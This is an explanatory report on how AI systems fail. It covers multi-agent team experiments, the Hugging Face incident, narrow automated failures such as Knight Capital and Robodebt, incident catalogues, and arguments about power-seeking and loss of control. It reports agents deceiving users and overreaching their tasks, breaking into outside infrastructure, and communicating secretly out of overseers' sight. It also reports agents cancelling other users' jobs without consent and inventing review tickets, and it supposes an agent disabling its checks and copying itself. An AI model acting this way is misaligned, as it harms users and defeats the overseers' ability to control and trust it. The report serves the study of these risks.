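*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used controlled experiments to make that kind of comparison in more ordinary work, between single agents and teams of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

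No program could do both. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Adding $500 for each of the others brings the average to at least $1,445 per patient.

The teams' programs usually missed more patients than a single agent's did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tests a model alone, or in a team on one task, can't predict how a team of its copies will handle another task.

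Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the sepsis transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across all the models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The table shows how much of that difference remained after they adjusted for each behaviour.

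| Adjusted for | Remaining advantage of a single agent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 points |
| Testing | 18 points |
| Testing and noticing the harm | 17 points |
| Testing, noticing the harm and trying to fix it | 4 points |

The three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap, and the largest drop comes from attempts to fix the problem. This suggests that teams often saw the harm but didn't try to fix it. But the researchers didn't control which runs attempted a fix, so something else could have produced both the attempt and the better result. The explanation also worked less well for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

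Leaving a colleague's code alone is often correct. The tests of overreach in the previous section would count it as good behaviour, and an agent that rewrites other people's work uninvited causes other problems. But every agent on a team can respect its boundaries and still leave nobody responsible for the whole.

This helps explain which remedies worked. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. Telling all eight programmers they were personally responsible for safety was also unreliable. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote at the start. Unlike the lead, the specification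 seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious, not by increasing testing or repairs.

A higher safety score doesn't always mean a better decision, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case but cost four times the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard of aligned behaviour, so the gap measures how far a team departs from that choice. They tested only Claude models. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap between teams and single agents, but most of the other models showed smaller gaps.

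### One agent for each user

Agents increasingly interact with agents that work for somebody else. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) created 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource. In some runs, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message one another. In others, a single agent served everyone. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result in three of the four environments.

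| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips. One user made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

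The reasons differed between environments. Many agents in the larger computing teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group bookings, someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context in only 47% to 67% of cases. In the rest, it ordered without waiting to read its messages.

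These are mostly failures of skill or of the surrounding software. Other failures are closer to misalignment, because an agent served its own user at someone else's expense. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so a developer who looked only at the group's output would have preferred them. This is a practical case of the problem of several principals, since each agent may follow its own user's wishes and still wrong other users.

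Each environment also needed its own remedy. In the computing task, teams of four and eight outperformed the single shared agent once they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, telling agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%. Putting one agent in charge of checkout did not improve group bookings, but a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages did. When the researchers reran bookings that had failed with Opus 5, 73% succeeded with the check and 46% without it.

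A shared agent receives everyone's requests directly, which is an advantage unrelated to responsibility. Part of the gap therefore comes from the difficulty of passing information around. Many real users also couldn't choose a shared agent or a lead, because rival firms would have to trust the same system with their plans. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a lead may not exist when agents meet by chance in a shared workspace.

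Whether a lead agent makes a group safer depends on the lead's goal. The organiser on the Hugging Face message board divided up work and avoided duplication, which made the group better at cheating. The safety lead in *Aligning AI Teams* worked because its instructions put it in charge of preventing harm.

### How far the incident applies to ordinary use

The Hugging Face incident happened under several unusual conditions. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. It was taking a hacking test that included many impossible tasks, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, those safeguards reduced the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even so, most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board.

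Other facts make the incident harder to dismiss. The first note came from an agent that couldn't reach a protein database, and broken links and missing permissions are common in ordinary office work. Some of the attackers were copies of a model that the public uses. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated the intentions of developers or users. METR also notes reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

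These cases show that the behaviour is not unique to one experiment, but they don't show how often it occurs in everyday use. Even a hundredfold drop in the rate might leave many incidents, because a popular product can run a hundred times as many agents as a test does. Whether those agents could influence one another depends on what they share. OpenAI's agents needed only one internal service that they could all write to, and agents working for different customers already use the same code repositories, booking systems and public websites.

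## Do general-purpose systems fail faster than narrow ones?

Narrow systems can fail very fast. In 2012 a stock-trading program with a single job made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, nearly 90,000 a minute, and lost its owner more than $460 million. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and The Decoder reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions in that time, or about five a minute. General-purpose systems may compare differently with narrow ones on onset (the time before the first failure), spread (how quickly a failure reaches many people) and detection lag (how long it goes unnoticed).

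### Narrow systems that did harm within minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used an automated program called an order router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, traces the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) to a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. This function originally used a counter to stop when it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function after the change.

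In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that once switched on the old function, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old function, which no longer had anything to make it stop. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

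The flaw had existed for seven years but did harm within minutes of the first live order that triggered it, so whether the failure was slow or fast depends on the starting point. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up, but their monitoring tool didn't show the limits and couldn't stop the orders.

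Knight's failure was a software fault, made much worse by missing controls. The router had no mistaken objective, and working code would have solved the problem. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, it noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is closer to misalignment. A mutual fund wanted to protect its shares against a fall in the market, so it used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the sale took about 20 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The algorithm sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

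An algorithm that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume can speed up its selling even when no new buyers appear. If 10,000 contracts are traded in one minute, it sells 900 in the next. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700. In the 2010 flash crash, the index fell about 3% in four minutes, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. MarketWatch (2010) reported that the Dow Jones average of leading American shares dropped nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close down 348.

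The rule used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb, and it omitted price, which the fund presumably cared about. The algorithm followed its settings, but they didn't match what its user wanted. It had not learned this behaviour in training, so the case is weak evidence about how models acquire bad aims.

FOW adds that the same fund had made a sale of similar size or larger within the previous 12 months, partly by hand. The two sales are a rare example of the same task done at two levels of autonomy. But the market was already under stress on 6 May, so the crash can't be blamed on the extra autonomy alone.

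### Narrow systems that went uncorrected for years

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging would show them earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even after they lost their job. The government then claimed a debt unless the person could prove that the figure was wrong.

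The scheme unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The policy was at fault, not the software, which did the arithmetic as officials intended. The scheme was misaligned with the interests of the people it affected, but a system that followed its operators' instructions better would have done the same harm.

Robodebt also shows that people can notice a failure years before it is corrected. A royal commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that such a method had no legal basis. Recipients were complaining publicly by early 2017, but the government didn't concede in court until November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

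In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It demanded that many of them repay whole years of benefits, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small error. From 2013, a risk-scoring model helped choose which applications officials would check, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

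Most of that harm came from policy, because the harsh repayment rules and the first wrongful accusations predated the model. The model added a misaligned proxy by treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Like predictive policing, such a program also influences who is later recorded as an offender. Officials reviewed the applications the model selected, so the system had less autonomy than Knight's router, but their review did not stop the harm.

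| System | How long the failure lasted | Reach | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's order router | 45 minutes | 154 stocks and everyone trading them | Software fault |
| Mutual fund's selling algorithm | About 20 minutes | Much of the US stock market | Misalignment through a poor proxy |
| Robodebt | About four years | About 433,000 people | Bad policy |
| Dutch risk-scoring model | Several years | Part of a scandal affecting tens of thousands of families | Bad policy and a misaligned model |

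Autonomy helps explain the speed of the two trading failures, because no person approved each order, but not why the two benefits failures lasted so long. Knight was losing its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop. In the benefits cases, the government was collecting the money, while the people harmed had to prove that they owed nothing and couldn't switch the system off.

### How much autonomy do agents have in practice?

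General-purpose agents don't always have more freedom than these older programs did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by customers' agents. It also examined sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which Anthropic could follow a piece of work from start to finish.

The median uninterrupted run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and that had barely changed in months. Only the longest runs grew much. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and it has declined somewhat since. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent or given it more ambitious work.

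People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of runs, compared with 5% for newer users. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it.

A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls made by Anthropic's customers, and 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person seemed to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded a person's involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds. Anthropic also could not see whether customers reviewed the work later,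 or whether some of the actions were only tests.

The study measures autonomy, not misconduct, so it can't show how often the agents failed. But it shows that a broad system can have less autonomy than a narrow one, since nobody approved any of the millions of orders that Knight's router sent. If general-purpose agents had caused less damage than trading programs by early 2026, closer supervision might be the reason.

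### What records of misconduct contain

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases where agents clearly and deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and deception. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and acted deceptively, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

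The collection belongs to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February and March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

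METR found 18 of these 44 cases in its own tests, took 24 from public documents and received 2 anonymously from companies. It had found more than 100 successful cheats in its tests and kept only the most interesting ones. The catalogue is therefore good evidence of what agents can do, but it doesn't show how often they do it or whether that is changing over time.

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of uses, which developers hold for their own products. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, for example, but METR's catalogue contains only three incidents from an OpenAI blog post, with no count of the sessions without incidents. Anthropic does report a rate for oversteps in real use, fewer than 0.01% of completions, but no similar figure exists for a narrow system.

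The largest collection comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered nearly 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. They looked for scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) and related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. Each post had to include an image or a link to a shared chat, since either might provide a transcript to check.

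One model filtered the posts down to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. They tested the scoring on 52 posts, where Claude's scores matched the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers' scores matched each other.

Most of the evidence was only moderately strong. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the minimum score of 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post shaming the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. Several of the most harmful cases look more like lack of skill than scheming. When a user asked Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a cache, for example, it erased an entire drive. Shaffer Shane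 and colleagues accept that misreading instructions could explain many such cases better.

The monthly count rose from 65 to 319 during the study. Later figures come from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the same centre runs using posts on X. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the observatory's totals for June and July.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
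|---|---|---|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February – 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

In August, The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) accurately compared July with June but left out the higher rate in late winter. If the observatory's counting method stayed the same, the daily rate in July only returned to that earlier level. The figures rose greatly after autumn 2025, then fell and recovered.

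### Why the counts cannot settle the question

Use of agents grew while the incident counts were rising. According to the autonomy study, Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic has also reported that coding agents now work on more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025.

Growth of this size could explain much of the increase in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, while the number of posts that passed their initial filter grew by a factor of 1.7. If use of agents doubled and people became 1.7 times as likely to post about any given incident, the count would rise by a factor of 3.4, and agents would need to misbehave only about 1.4 times as often to explain the rest. If use tripled, the agents' behaviour need not have changed. The example probably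 overstates the change in reporting, since more use also produces more posts, but nobody has measured either factor well enough to separate them.

Reporting is also voluntary. Of the 24 public cases in METR's catalogue, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models and 3 from OpenAI. That split may reflect how much each company discloses more than how its agents behave. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Posts on X leave out failures that programmers didn't notice or that their employers forbid them to share.

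Definitions of an incident vary even more. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, added 148 incidents from May through July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Loss of Control Observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone. The OECD's incident monitor covers news of all the nearly 700 cases in the London study in a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Another entry in the same monitor counts job cuts at Barclays, a bank that was using more AI, as an incident, though nobody would call them a loss of control.

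The London study could hardly have found a narrow system's failure, which is the larger problem for this question. Its search terms included the names of AI models and companies, and it looked for transcripts of conversations and commands. A faulty order router has no conversation to capture. A count of zero for narrow systems would therefore not indicate how often they fail.

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. Disclosure would improve the incident figures for general-purpose systems, especially if companies also published how many tasks their agents performed. A comparison would still need the same figures for narrow systems.

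### A fair comparison

A company that pays thousands of invoices a week could test whether general-purpose systems fail faster by randomly assigning half the invoices to a program that only pays invoices and half to a general-purpose agent. Both would have the same payment limits and access to the same accounts, and the same staff would check their logs. The company would record how many invoices each handled before its first unauthorised payment, how many suppliers were affected within an hour, and how long staff took to notice.

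The trial would have to be large. If the narrow program made one unauthorised payment per 10,000 invoices and the agent made two, each would need to handle about 235,000 invoices to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Detection lag would be easier to study, because researchers could plant the same wrong payment in both sets of logs and time how long staff took to find it.

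This trial would hold the task constant, so it would miss any effect of doing many tasks at once. A second trial could compare one agent that handles invoices, translation and scheduling with three programs that each handle one of those tasks. Researchers could also give the agent only the invoice tools in one group and every tool in another. If it overstepped more often with every tool, the cause would be its wider permissions, not its general training.

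No published study appears to have run either trial. Experiments have compared a model in chat with the same model as an agent, and a single agent with a team of agents, but they used a general-purpose model on both sides. This may be partly because few companies would deliberately keep two systems for the same job, and rare failures would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory simulation.

### Onset, spread and detection lag

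No evidence shows that a general-purpose system fails sooner than a narrow one at any given task. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) argues that both language models and game-playing agents are sometimes misaligned, and that the problem doesn't depend on a particular design. A broader system does have its first failure sooner across all its tasks, which can wrongly suggest that it fails faster at each one. If a model does 50 tasks and each goes wrong after 100 days on average, at random and independently, the first failure comes after an average of two days. Fifty separate narrow programs with the same reliability would also have their first failure after an average of two days.

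A general-purpose system probably starts to fail sooner than a narrow one when customers give it work that nobody tested. Its maker can't test every job that customers will invent, while the maker of an invoice program can test it on invoices. Narrow systems can also face an untested situation on the first morning, as Knight's missed server shows, though better testing might have found that one.

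The case that general-purpose systems fail faster is stronger for how failures spread, but it depends on how companies distribute the models. Because many products share the same few models, one flawed update could affect coding, customer service and medical paperwork at the same time. A flaw in a narrow program can spread this way only within its own line of work. Even so, the fastest failure recorded here involved a narrow program, which failed so quickly because it could act thousands of times a second and had direct access to the market. A general-purpose agent with the same access could send orders just as fast by writing its own trading program.

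In the known cases, detection times for general-purpose and narrow systems overlap completely. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. One user in the London study reported that Grok, a chatbot from xAI, had invented review queues and ticket numbers for months. Among narrow systems, Robodebt lasted for years, while Knight's staff noticed trouble at once but took 45 minutes to stop it. These cases can't be used to estimate an average detection time, because they include only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

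In some kinds of work, mistakes by general-purpose systems may still plausibly take longer to discover than those by narrow ones. Anthropic points out that people can test software before releasing it, whereas in other fields checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it. A company that uses an agent because it has no tax lawyer may not discover a mistake in the agent's tax advice until the authorities do.

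## How do breadth and autonomy change the harm a failure can do?

A system that rarely fails can still do more harm than one that fails often, if it does more work or if each failure costs more. A rough estimate of the harm a system does in a day is

expected harm = actions × departure rate × share not caught in time × harm per departure.

The departure rate is the fraction of actions that depart from what people wanted. Catching a departure in time means stopping or reversing it before it does harm. The last term is the average harm done by the departures that get through. This may differ from the average for all departures, because reviewers may find the obvious mistakes and miss the subtle ones.

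### An assistant and an agent compared

Suppose an office has a chat assistant, whose suggestions a person reads before using them, and an agent that handles letters and files by itself.

| | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 100 | 10,000 |
| Departure rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Departures per day | 1 | 20 |
| Share not caught in time | 10% | 50% |
| Uncaught departures per day | 0.1 | 10 |
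| Uncaught departures per 1,000 actions | 1 | 1 |

The agent errs a fifth as often per action but leaves 100 times as many errors uncaught. The last row shows that the whole increase comes from the volume of work, because the agent's lower departure rate offsets the weaker checking. Whether the office is worse off depends on what would have happened to the other 9,900 actions. The agent has added no harm if staff would have done them with the same rate of uncaught errors. But if nobody would have done them, the office has to weigh about ten new errors a day against the value of the extra work.

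The agent's errors may also cost more, because it sends letters instead of only drafting them. If each uncaught error costs $20 for the assistant and $200 for the agent, the daily harm is $2 for the assistant and $2,000 for the agent.

An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the agent's uncaught departures cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is then about $1,010, and 99% of it comes from the single expensive case. At ten uncaught departures a day, the first 30 days have a 74% chance of passing without a disaster. In that case, the office would estimate the average cost at $10 per departure, about a hundredth of the true figure.

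### Access and reversibility

The harm a failure can do depends largely on what the system has access to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI failures could grow into catastrophes, argues that an autonomous system's potential to affect the outside world comes from a combination of capability, autonomy and access, so the same model can be nearly harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. An agent that can read a company's financial records may leak them, and if it can also make payments, it may empty the company's bank accounts. With permission to change the company's software, it could break a product for every customer at once, and with control of a power grid, it could harm people who have no connection to the company.

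An AI agent with limited direct access can still cause harm. In an example from Sienicki and Sienicki, an agent can read a database but not change it. It can still cause a wrong change if a person acts on its report, or if its output goes to another program with wider permissions.

Irreversible actions are risky because checking them afterwards is too late to prevent harm. In Anthropic's sample of its customers' tool calls, about 0.8% seemed irreversible. At that rate, the office agent would take 80 irreversible actions a day. If 0.2% of those are departures, it would make an irreversible mistake about once every six days. An office that reviews the logs each evening would discover these mistakes too late to prevent them.

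Reversible damage can also take a lot of work to repair. In an interview about the incident, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters of machines after the attack by OpenAI's agents.

### One model behind many services

Failures do more harm when services that back each other up share a model. Suppose a city has ten hospitals, and each hospital's scheduling system has a 1% chance of failing on any day. If only one system fails, the other hospitals take that hospital's patients, and the harm is 1 unit. If all ten fail together, the patients have nowhere to go, and the harm is 100 units.

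Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. A failure at one hospital does about 1 unit of harm, while simultaneous failures at all ten do 100. If the systems are unrelated, several rarely fail together, so the expected harm is about 0.1 units a day. If all ten hospitals use one model and it fails everywhere at once, the expected harm is 1% of 100, or 1 unit a day. The shared model's expected harm is ten times greater, even though an average of 0.1 hospitals have a failure each day in both cases.

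Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point in general terms. The total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses in each service, whether or not the failures are related, but an analyst who studies each service alone may misestimate those losses. They also distinguish a common fault, which stops several services at once, from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. A shared model directly creates the risk of a common fault, while a cascade requires a further link between services, such as a phone network's dependence on electricity.

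### Dependence

Switching off a system becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. A firm can stop a faulty accounting agent and continue by hand only if it has kept its bookkeepers. Otherwise it has to choose between faulty accounts and no accounts, and may leave the agent running after it discovers the fault.

Dependence could also reduce human control without any sudden disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe institutions gradually delegating so much that people lose meaningful influence over decisions. They argue that delegation alone does not amount to permanent loss of control, and that the danger lies in people also losing the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions able to change course.

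Breadth can also reduce harm, because the same general ability that lets one model serve many industries can help those industries detect faults and recover from disruption. A city could get most of the benefit with less of the risk by using several unrelated models, if their developers did not train them on the same flawed data.

### From costly errors to loss of control

A sufficiently capable agent could change the four terms that the formula treats as fixed. If the office agent disabled its checks and started nine copies of itself, uncaught departures would rise from 10 a day to 200, even if its departure rate stayed the same. At that point, an ordinary failure begins to resemble loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General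 Assembly, uses that term for cases where people can't reliably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts by itself.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect more danger from more capable systems:

- Severe misalignment becomes more likely, meaning that a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them. More capable systems can do more reasoning that nobody can read, and developers may rely more on training methods that encourage misalignment, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks.
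- Companies use capable systems more, give them wider permissions and check them less, because this is productive.
- A misaligned system can do more with its opportunities. It could quietly sabotage security or safety research in its assigned job, or escape the company's control. Taking over the world would require far more ability, because the system would have to outcompete humans.

Together, these could raise every term in the formula. If each of the four terms tripled, expected harm would rise 81-fold, which helps explain why Redwood Research expects risk to grow quickly once AI can replace much human intellectual work. Redwood roughly guesses that, if a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, the danger from systems that make AI research three times as fast is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The equivalent chance is 5% for systems that make research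 ten times as fast and 25% for systems just able to automate it fully.

Redwood Research calls these numbers very uncertain, and they are based on judgement rather than a record of past cases. The first reason is the hardest to check. In Anthropic's sandbox test, Claude Mythos 5.2 overstepped far less often than Mythos 5, so newer models do not always misbehave more. But a test of visible oversteps may miss the strategic deception that worries Redwood.

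### Would a misaligned agent seek power?

A widely discussed argument connects misalignment to catastrophe through the pursuit of power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which holds that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
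3. Building aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion depends on all six steps. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 26%. At 95% per step, it is 74%. Small disagreements about each step can therefore produce a large disagreement about the conclusion.

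Thorstad concentrates on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because it helps with almost any goal. This idea supports the third and fourth steps. He replies that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if agents would accept permanently disempowering humanity to achieve their goals, which is a much stronger claim than that they have a general interest in power.

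Small misalignments do not show that an AI would disempower people. An agent that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned in a strict sense, but that gives it no reason to do so. Thorstad accepts that training can produce wrong goals, such as the simulated gardener that put a bucket over its head so it could no longer see dry tomato plants. He argues that language models understand human values too well to make such errors on a catastrophic scale. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

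That exchange is weak evidence about agents. Models that refuse a request in chat sometimes carry it out when they have tools, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task before continuing. A system that understands a rule may still break it. But the incident supports part of Thorstad's case, since the agents were trying to get a better score on a test, not to gain control over people.

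Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021), which shows that keeping options open is best for most possible sets of values. In a simplified example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Shutting down comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings of the four outcomes, so the other three-quarters favour staying on.

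Thorstad responds with a trick he calls Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown outcome with a closed world of many harmless outcomes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains ten of the 13 possible outcomes, 77% of the orderings of those outcomes now favour going there. A sophisticated agent would probably treat Dreamland much like being switched off, so we can predict little about what it will do by counting outcomes. More basically, training does not pick an agent's values at random. Likewise, a person could commit many crimes, but it is not a matter of luck that they help an old lady across the street instead of robbing her.

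These objections are convincing reasons not to treat the theorem as evidence for catastrophe. However, the training experiments described earlier give a separate reason to expect some power-seeking. Training can reward an agent for gaining wider access to a computer, as it did when an OpenAI agent gained extra powers to change a post's time. There is now fairly good evidence that agents will seek limited power for limited ends, but no experiment has shown an agent seeking the kind of power that Carlsmith's fifth step requires.

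### Would people notice and stop it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a badly misaligned system would be given enough responsibility to cause a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less critical work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and would never put it in charge of a factory.

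Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit the power that people give AI and rely less on aligning powerful systems. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements resolved the question.

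Events since then have weakened the argument from earned trust. Summer Yue's email agent worked well for weeks on a test inbox before it deleted messages from her real one. A good record is even less informative when models can recognise tests. At OpenAI, early signs of trouble did not lead to a prompt shutdown. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) notes that, from late May, the company missed several chances to spot its agents' secret communication. Those agents also got access to Hugging Face by breaking in, not because anyone had decided to trust them with it.

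However, properly isolating the test machines would probably have prevented the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of ordinary engineering. They also concede that one company could be so large that its failure would do enormous damage before the market punished it. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They see such concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident itself. Their analysis leaves out military AI, where mistakes could be fast and irreversible.

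### How much evidence each link needs

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to keep evidence of one danger from passing as evidence of another. They break a catastrophe into a chain of events:

hazardous behaviour → real-world effects → spread → failed intervention → civilisation-scale catastrophe → failed recovery → permanent outcome.

Each causal step needs its own evidence. The permanent outcome could be human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a lasting loss of human influence, and each requires a different explanation. Extinction is especially hard to cause because people live in many places and could adapt in different ways, so even an unprecedented disaster would not be enough to explain how everyone died.

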